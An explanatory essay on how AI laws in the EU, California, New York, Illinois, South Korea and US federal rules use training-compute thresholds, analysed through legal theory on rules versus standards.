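# Rules, Standards and Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Law

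## What are rules and standards, and what is a training-compute threshold?

A training-compute threshold is a figure in a law that sorts AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. If a model's total passes the threshold, its developer may take on extra duties, such as reporting to a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's law on the most advanced models, or "frontier models", sets one ten times as high, at 10^26. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, the first working example was in US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

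Legal theorists have long distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers fix in advance, from standards, whose content a judge or regulator works out when a case comes up. A compute threshold looks like a rule, but whether it works as one depends on the legal consequences of crossing it and on how closely the number corresponds to the risk of serious harm that worries lawmakers.

### Rules and standards

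Speed limits are the usual example of the difference between rules and standards. "No one may drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule. A court applying it only has to find out how fast the car was going, and the weather, the road and the driver's skill don't change the legal result. "Everyone must drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. To apply it, the court has to look at the traffic, the visibility and the state of the road, and decide what speed was reasonable in those conditions.

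Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses the same pair of examples, a speed limit (here 65) and a duty to drive reasonably, and distinguishes them by what people can know before they act. Drivers can check the speedometer to see whether they are within the limit, but they can only predict whether a court would find their driving reasonable. Kaplow's economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), draws the distinction by timing, since a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets its content afterwards. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question. A speed law with different limits for rain, darkness and towing a trailer is complicated but still a rule if the text fixes every limit, while "drive reasonably" is a simple standard.

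Lawmakers who fix a line in advance have typical cases in mind, and the line will fit other cases badly. Suppose the 55 speed limit is meant to prevent dangerous driving. An alert driver doing 60 on a dry, straight, empty road breaks the limit but puts almost nobody at risk. The rule is over-inclusive because it catches a case that its purpose gives no reason to catch. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases it should catch given its purpose, such as a driver who endangers everyone nearby by doing 50 in thick fog. Moving the limit mostly exchanges one error for the other. A limit of 45 would catch the driver in the fog, but also many more safe drivers on clear days.

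A rule can also become more under-inclusive as people adjust their behaviour to it. Korobkin imagines a town that bans noise above 100 decibels at night. People who want to make as much noise as the law allows then know the exact limit, and a selfish neighbour can play a stereo at 99 decibels beside someone's bedroom window. A standard against unreasonable noise would cover this neighbour's conduct. In principle, standards avoid both over- and under-inclusion because judges can tailor them to each case, but judges make mistakes, so Korobkin says standards can be over- or under-inclusive in practice.

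Korobkin describes rules and standards as the two ends of a spectrum, and few real laws sit at either end. A speed limit moves towards the standard end if judges keep excusing drivers for reasons nobody could have listed beforehand, such as swerving to avoid a crash or rushing a sick friend to hospital. Precedent moves laws towards the rule end. For example, a law might require landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Once courts treat an earlier decision as settling that an apartment without heating is uninhabitable, the law contains a rule about heating, though it may remain a standard about insects and leaking roofs.

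California's speed law combines a standard with fixed rules. According to *Speed Limits*, from Los Angeles County Public Works, nobody may drive faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. The state also sets maximums of 65 mph on most highways and, unless signs show otherwise, 55 mph on two-lane undivided ones. A driver doing 50 in fog may still be breaking the law, because the standard also applies below the maximum. California has a third kind of limit, called prima facie. Under section 22351 of the California Vehicle Code, driving above a prima facie limit is unlawful unless the driver proves that the speed was safe at that time and place, while driving below it is lawful unless someone clearly proves that the speed was unsafe. Exceeding the limit therefore shifts the burden of proof to the driver, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption.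 The EU's threshold for AI models has a similar structure.

### Training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model receives text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts what comes next. The training software measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this process across trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations such as additions and multiplications on numbers that can have a fractional part.

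FLOP measures a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a compute threshold is more like a mileage limit than a speed limit. According to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, the chip would take about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Developers reach it in weeks or months by running thousands of chips together.

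Nobody has to count the operations one at a time. Most language models use a design called the transformer, and a transformer is "dense" if all its parameters take part in processing every token. For large dense transformers the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

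Take a planned model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The formula leaves out some operations that depend on how much text the model handles at once. For a model of this size, they are usually a small part of the total, and a modest error would not move the result across either threshold.

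Developers can check the figure with the Commission's other method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak achieved. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. Running at half that speed, 10,000 of them would need about 84 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a smaller model can take more compute than a larger one. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

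### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers care about whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. They chose compute mainly because it tends to rise with models' capabilities. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. Loss falls as developers add compute, together with parameters and data, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks such as answering exam questions.

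Compute is also easy to count. The Commission gave this as a reason for using a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to indicate which models count as general-purpose. It observed that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily, but conceded that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Outsiders can check the figure too. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out chips can verify how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's training data or the design of the model.

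It may matter even more to a regulator that training compute can be estimated before training starts, while a finished model's abilities can be tested only afterwards. A developer knows the planned number of parameters and tokens in advance, and has good commercial reasons to get the estimate right because large runs cost millions of dollars. Duties can therefore begin early, such as a duty to protect the model from theft during training.

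Heim and Koessler add two advantages. First, training with more compute costs more, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies. On their optimistic assumptions about the price of renting chips, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. Second, compute is hard to game in the short run. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model.

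The case for using compute rests largely on how it compares with the alternatives, and does not show that compute measures risk well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to begin from the outcome they want. This advice fits the definitions of over- and under-inclusion, because nobody can tell which cases a law wrongly covers or misses without first saying what the law is for.

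### From compute to risk

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what a law is meant to address. Speed is a fairly direct proxy for dangerous driving. Compute is a less direct proxy for risk, because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. Heim and Koessler divide this chain into three steps, from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

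In an invented example, the correlations between successive quantities on the path from compute to risk are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the relationships are linear and each quantity affects only the next one, the correlation between compute and risk is the product of the three, about 0.5, which is weaker than any single link.

Training compute can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to turn speech into text, which is a lot of compute for a narrow range of abilities. Compute can also understate what a model can do, because developers can improve it after the main training run by training it further on selected examples or teaching it to use tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while the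 further training itself usually takes only around 1% of the compute of the main run. Over time, better algorithms also let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations.

Abilities can also improve unevenly as training compute increases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and that scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly right answers, and the underlying progress may be gradual, as they suggest. This objection has limited force for a regulator, because in many dangerous tasks a nearly right answer does not work.

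Equally capable models can pose different risks, mostly because of factors outside the models themselves. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a company repair its products and help a criminal attack them. The harm depends on who has access and what they intend, whether defenders gain as much from the model as attackers do, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. The same model can therefore be a small danger in one year and a large one in another, just as driving at 50 miles an hour is much more dangerous in fog than on a clear day.

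The Institute for Law & AI warns in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that definitions built on proxies for proxies are especially likely to drift from their original purpose. One cause is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If legal duties begin at a certain amount of compute, developers have a reason to look for other ways to increase capability. This is compatible with Heim and Koessler's view that compute is hard to game, which holds for a fixed set of methods but not necessarily as methods change.

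### What the number can decide

How much these failures matter depends on how the law uses the threshold. A determinative threshold settles a model's legal status without further judgement, provided the model meets any other fixed conditions, so any mismatch between compute and risk leads to a mistake about who has to comply. A screening threshold only selects models for further judgement. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer and the regulator have to go through an examination, but the regulator can then exempt it. A dangerous model below the threshold escapes review unless the regulator has another way to reach it.

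A rebuttable presumption lies between a rule and a standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model does not belong in the regulated class, and the Commission decides. The Commission may also include models below that threshold. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an initial filter. Closer evidence, such as tests of what the model can do, would determine which safety measures its developer must eventually take.

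If training compute alone determines a model's legal status, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model can work out that status with one multiplication before paying for any chips, though in some cases the result will make little sense. If the compute figure only prompts a regulator to make a judgement, the regulator is more likely to treat the model according to the risk it poses, but the developer has to plan the training run without knowing what the regulator will decide.

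## What does the compute number decide in existing law?

Lawmakers have mostly set their thresholds at 10^23, 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but two laws with the same threshold can treat the same model differently because their other conditions differ. Under California's SB 53, a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a regulated "frontier model" even if it is harmless. South Korea also uses 10^26, but its safety duties apply only to systems above that figure that meet further conditions, including one about the risk they pose.

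### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Exceeding a threshold is necessary for a legal status if no model can have the status without exceeding it. It is sufficient if every model that exceeds it has the status. Under a plain speed limit of 55, driving faster than 55 is both necessary and sufficient for breaking the limit. Exceeding one of California's prima facie limits is neither necessary nor sufficient for breaking the law, because proof that the speed was safe or unsafe can change the result on either side of the limit.

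If exceeding the compute number is enough to put a model in the regulated class, the law risks over-inclusion because it can't exempt harmless models above the number. It risks under-inclusion if a model must exceed the number to be in the class, since it then can't cover dangerous models below it. A law can avoid both problems by making the number neither sufficient nor necessary, but then someone has to judge each model on other grounds.

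The table applies this test to the main laws and to three earlier American definitions that are not in force. A "yes" in the last column assumes that the model or investment meets the law's other conditions. For example, the state laws cover general-purpose models but not a model that only forecasts the weather.

| Law | Training compute | Effect of exceeding the number | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
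|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | The model is a "frontier model" | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | The law presumes that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class | No | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | More than 10^23 | The model is probably general-purpose, if it also produces certain kinds of output | No | No |
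| US Treasury outbound-investment rule (2024), ban | More than 10^25, or 10^24 with mainly biological data | US investors may not invest in the developer | No | Yes |
| US Treasury outbound-investment rule (2024), notice | More than 10^23 | US investors must notify the Treasury | No | Yes, unless the ban applies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | Safety duties apply if the system meets two further conditions | Yes | No |
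| Executive Order 14110 (revoked), temporary definition | More than 10^26, or 10^23 with mainly biological data | The developer must report to the government | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10^26 | The model is a "covered model" | No | Yes |
| California SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | The model is covered if training also cost over $100 million | Yes, for newly trained models | No |

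### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies the term "frontier model" to a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the act in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Because integer operations count toward the threshold, a developer cannot avoid it by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

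Under the definition, a foundation model is a frontier model if and only if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The definition does not consider what the model can do, so a developer cannot get a model exempted by showing that it is harmless, and officials cannot include a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

The words defining a foundation model are less exact. "Broad" and "wide range" are the language of a standard, and someone could dispute whether they fit, for example, a model trained mainly on protein sequences. Such disputes will rarely arise over large chatbots, which plainly meet all three parts of the definition. Whether the law covers those models depends almost entirely on their training compute.

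The compute total includes the original training run and later changes to the model. The text lists fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the threshold after the original run has ended.

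SB 53 also classifies companies. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in annual revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Compute alone therefore doesn't decide this second status, but the revenue test is also a fixed number, so the classification is still a rule.

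The duties depend heavily on revenue. A start-up with revenue of $40 million that releases a model above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report giving facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with revenue above $500 million must do all this and also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of any assessments of such risks from its internal use of its models.

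Many of these duties are standards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Deciding whether a risk is foreseeable and material takes judgement, and a large developer must describe how it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California thus uses a rule to select developers and leaves them much of the judgement about risk.

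The legislature knew that the definition might miss dangerous models. In SB 53's findings, it acknowledged that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the compute threshold but does not require them to.

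New York now has the same definition, though its first version was quite different. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The original act covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning a smaller model trained with the help of the larger one's output, if the compute for it cost more than $5 million.

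Exceeding 10^26 operations was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be in the original act's class. A distilled model could qualify with far less compute, and a model above the number could fall outside the class if its training cost too little. The amendments removed both the cost floor and the distillation clause. The class now includes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million, which the cost floor would have excluded, but a distilled model no longer qualifies merely because it came from a frontier model.

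The current text of the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats California's definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model and both kinds of developer almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an amending bill, limits the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Such a university could therefore train a frontier model for academic research without taking on the act's duties for that research.

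Illinois adopted the same number in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines developers slightly differently. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough compute, but omits the phrase "intends to use". A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and has completed 9 × 10^25 is already a frontier developer in California and New York because of what it intends to use. In Illinois, it could argue that no frontier model exists yet, though the words "initiates the training of" weaken that argument.

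The three states attach different consequences to the same status. A frontier developer has 15 days to report most critical safety incidents in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. From 2028, Illinois will also require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. Wrongly including a large company's model in the definition would therefore burden the company more in Illinois, by adding an annual audit to its other duties.

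### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act treats training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the text as amended up to July 2026, gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as a model "with systemic risk". Either it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

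The 400-billion-parameter model planned for 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore start inside the EU's class but fall well below California's threshold. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold, or of learning that the model would cross it. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the developer to include in the notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments.

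Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model presents no systemic risk even though it meets the capability condition. The European Commission's FAQ also lets developers argue that the model lacks high impact capabilities. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that performs far below the leading ones can therefore contest the capability itself, which will usually be easier than proving that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk.

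A developer that waits for the Commission to accept its arguments before starting on the extra duties also risks breaking the law in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the developer hears of the decision. The duties include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

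A model below 10^25 FLOP can enter the class in two ways. If an evaluation shows that it has high impact capabilities, it meets the first condition without the presumption, and its developer must notify the Commission, as it would for a model above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model itself, using criteria in an annex to the Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* correctly says that the EU number is not necessary for classification, but it also calls the number sufficient, which is true only if the developer does not rebut the presumption.

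Like California's prima facie speed limit, the EU's presumption shifts the burden of proof to whoever exceeds the number. A driver below the limit also has a presumption in their favour, but Article 51 contains no presumption that a model below 10^25 FLOP lacks high impact capabilities. Low compute is therefore no defence if the model turns out to match the most advanced ones.

### The Commission's lower number

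The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk class to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The Act describes these models by their generality and the range of tasks they can perform. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that it is an indication that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text.

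A model can exceed 10^23 FLOP and produce the right kind of output without being general-purpose. The guidelines give the example of a speech-to-text model, which produces language and uses ten times that much compute but is excluded because its abilities are narrow. The law firm Freshfields gives image upscaling, which raises a picture's resolution, as another task too narrow to make a model general-purpose. A model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it is general enough and performs a wide range of tasks competently.

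The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is roughly the compute that developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large data set. Its draft had proposed 10^22. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's experts looked at eight reference models, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At least one of the models used to support the threshold therefore falls below it.

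The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer would still be unwise to ignore the number, because the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. On Korobkin's spectrum between rules and standards, the legal definition of a general-purpose model is near the standard end, and the guidelines make its everyday application somewhat more rule-like. A company with a chatbot trained on 5 × 10^23 FLOP knows how the Commission will probably classify it, but a company with a speech-transcription model still has to compare the model's abilities with the definition.

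The guidelines use another number to help decide who is responsible for a modified model. A company that changes somebody else's general-purpose model may become a "provider" with its own legal duties if the change uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took, and the original is a model with systemic risk, it can use a third of the 10^25 threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This figure too is only indicative, because the legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

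### Investment limits and South Korea's combined test

The US Treasury's outbound-investment rule uses training compute to regulate certain American investments in companies with specified ties to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. As issued in October 2024, it prohibits an investment if the company is developing an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. If the system is not in a prohibited category but took more than 10^23 operations, the investor may go ahead but must notify the Treasury.

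An investment in a Chinese company developing a system with 5 × 10^23 operations would thus normally require notice, while the same investment would be illegal if the system took 3 × 10^25. Whatever the compute, the rule also bans investment in companies developing AI systems for certain military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses, and requires notice for some other uses. The compute thresholds let regulators cover powerful general-purpose systems without proving what anyone intends to do with them.

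An outside investor may not know how a Chinese company trained its model, so the investor's liability depends on what it knew or had reason to know, including what it could have learned through a reasonable and diligent inquiry. Although the compute threshold is a rule, the test for an adequate inquiry is a standard, and applying it takes judgement.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. Under the decree, the duties apply only if a system was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses the most advanced AI technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

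South Korea's 10^26 FLOP figure is therefore necessary but not sufficient for these particular duties to apply, which makes it a screening threshold. A low-risk system trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP may fall outside the duties, an exception California does not offer. A dangerous system trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is outside both these duties and California's class. Developers above the threshold also have less certainty than in California, because "most advanced" and "serious" require judgement even when the compute total is clear.

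### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, where it was meant to be temporary. The order's main definition was a broad standard. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

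The order told the Department of Commerce to write the technical conditions that would determine which developers had to report to the government. Until it did, reporting duties covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. For general-purpose models, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, exceeding the temporary threshold was both necessary and sufficient to trigger those duties. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might have fully met the broad description of a dangerous model, but its developer would not have had to report it under that threshold.

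California's SB 1047, a more demanding predecessor of SB 53, went through two definitions of the models it covered before Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Exceeding the number was therefore sufficient for coverage but not necessary.

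The final version replaced the performance test with a minimum compute cost. It covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Exceeding 10^26 operations thus became necessary for these models but was no longer sufficient. Models made by fine-tuning a covered model had a separate test, which required at least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million.

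Two hypothetical models show how the versions could have come to differ in what they covered. The first takes only 4 × 10^25 operations to train, but better methods should let it perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26. The second takes 2 × 10^26 operations but costs only $60 million to train because computing has become cheaper. The May version would have covered the first for its expected performance and the second for its compute, but the final version would have covered neither.

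The price of compute determines whether the cost floor would have mattered in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that training above 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million, so the floor left the bill's scope unchanged in the short term. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the floor would already have excluded some models just above the compute threshold. The final definition also left some room for judgement despite its two exact figures, because the developer was to assess the cost "reasonably".

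### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress has not passed a law defining frontier models, but some recent proposals use the same compute threshold as the states. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that the definition in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, matches California's. If Congress enacted that wording, a foundation model would be a frontier model if and only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, as in California.

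The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same project. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that the bill as introduced defines frontier models by a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust by regulation. As in the state laws, the duties of a developer that crosses the threshold would depend largely on its size. Large developers would have to publish a safety plan, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to check their work.

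Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has offered lawmakers a Frontier Model Transparency Framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares it with state bills and the EU's rules, quotes Anthropic as saying that it "applies only to the largest AI systems and developers". Lawmakers could pursue that general aim with a compute threshold, a revenue threshold or both. If they required both, as the states do for large frontier developers, a small company with an unusually capable model would escape the duties even if its training compute was far above the compute threshold.

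## When does legal theory favour a rule over a standard?

California's lawmakers defined a frontier model mostly by a number, while South Korea's left much more for officials to work out later. Since the 1970s, economists have studied which approach costs society less. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) reasoned that precision costs money to produce but saves money in later disputes, so lawmakers should add it only while the savings exceed the cost. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, applied this approach to government agencies, and Kaplow (1992) reorganised it around when the costs arise. Other writers defend rules and standards on grounds that have little to do with cost, such as equal treatment and the limits of official power.

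### The costs of making, learning and applying a law

Kaplow counts what lawmakers spend making a law, what people who want to obey it spend learning what it requires, and what courts or agencies spend applying it. A rule usually costs more to make, because lawmakers have to work out its content beforehand. A standard leaves that work for lawyers and courts to do later.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a law against polluting the water supply. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release. A standard might forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and let a court decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. The legislature has to pay toxicologists to study each chemical to write a good list. Under the standard, each factory that is unsure about a chemical has to pay for its own advice, and the court has to hear from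 toxicologists in every dispute.

Frequent cases favour a rule over a standard only if they are similar enough for one answer to fit many of them. If 5,000 factories discharge the same solvent, the legislature can study it once and every factory can look up the answer. Under a standard that left the question open, many factories would pay for almost identical studies, so the rule is much cheaper overall. But if the law has to deal with thousands of unusual by-products, each of which one factory might release once, the legislature would waste money studying substances that nobody ever releases. It would be cheaper to wait and study the few that lead to disputes.

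The cost of learning the law also affects what people do. If an activity is worth $20,000 to a factory owner, but legal advice on whether a vague standard allows it costs $50,000, the owner will probably guess whether it is legal. Some owners will give up harmless activities, while others will go ahead with harmful ones. A rule that people can look up cheaply reduces both kinds of mistake, as long as its content is sound.

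Precedent reduces a standard's disadvantage, because once a court has ruled that the solvent is hazardous, the other 4,999 factories know how the law treats it. But precedents build up slowly when cases are rare, and a decision about one unusual by-product may be little help in predicting the next. A standard for rare and varied cases therefore stays uncertain for longer, though it may still cost less than a rule.

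### Simple rules and complex standards

A rule can make finer distinctions than a standard. A judge applying a standard may consider everything relevant, but Kaplow points out in a 1997 entry that judges and officials have limited time and money. A jury asked to decide a fair tax for each household would not reproduce all the distinctions in a tax code. A fair comparison of rules and standards therefore has to separate how complex a law is from when its content is decided.

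Laws on AI can combine the answers in four ways:

| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Content fixed in advance** | One compute threshold for all foundation models | Different thresholds for different kinds of model and training data |
| **Content settled case by case** | A regulator asks whether a model is "dangerous" and looks mainly at its size | A regulator weighs a model's abilities, its users, its safeguards and the harm it could do |

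The crudeness of a single compute threshold is therefore not enough to justify a standard, because lawmakers could write a more detailed rule. The US Treasury did this by setting a lower threshold for systems trained mainly on biological data. A standard can also be crude in practice. An agency with a small staff that had to find the "dangerous" models might pick the largest ones. That would sort models about as crudely as a compute threshold and give developers less warning.

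Detail in a law is more valuable when the harm varies greatly from case to case and people can easily find out which kind of case is theirs. Kaplow imagines complicated rules about which roads trucks carrying hazardous materials may use. Most drivers never carry such materials and can ignore the rules. Regular carriers will study them, which may be expensive but is worthwhile if they then avoid dangerous routes. Likewise, an AI law isn't necessarily too complicated just because a few large companies spend heavily on understanding it. A university training small models can skip the details of how to count operations, while a company planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations will read them closely.

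When a law relies on self-reporting, Kaplow notes, making it more detailed can lead people to gather information only to decide what to report. Spending on that information does not improve their behaviour. For example, a developer close to a threshold of 10^26 operations might pay engineers to work out whether certain experiments count toward the total, but their answer would not make the model safer.

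Diver divides precision into three qualities. A law is transparent if its words have clear and widely accepted meanings, accessible if people can apply it to their own situation without too much effort, and congruent if its results match its purpose. Diver's main example is a US regulation that barred pilots from flying commercial airliners after their sixtieth birthday. It was transparent, but it grounded many safe pilots and let some unsafe younger ones continue. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" looks more congruent, but people would disagree about what it means. Tables combining age, flying experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements might be transparent and congruent, but they would be less accessible because they would be hard to use.

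Diver shows that if regulators add an exception for healthy pilots to the age limit, the same problems return in the wording of the exception. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague. One for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but it measures the wrong thing. One based on detailed medical tables would be hard to apply.

Exceptions to a compute threshold have similar problems. The EU lets a developer argue that its model presents no systemic risk, but the developer has to guess which arguments the Commission will accept. The $100 million cost floor in the final version of California's SB 1047 was clearer, but cheaper chips could have put a dangerous model outside the law without making it any safer. A formula that adjusts compute for data quality and training methods might track capability more closely, but developers would find it much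 harder to apply before training.

Diver based the article partly on a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. ACUS has generally favoured precise rules. Diver is more guarded about the pilots' age limit, which seems cheaper to enforce than a ban on unreasonable risk because a clear line produces fewer disputes. But an arbitrary line also attracts challenges and requests for waivers, and handling these can use up much of the savings. Congress raised the limit to 65 in 2007, nearly half a century after regulators adopted it. The leading developers of frontier models can likewise afford to challenge a compute threshold that they think is wrong.

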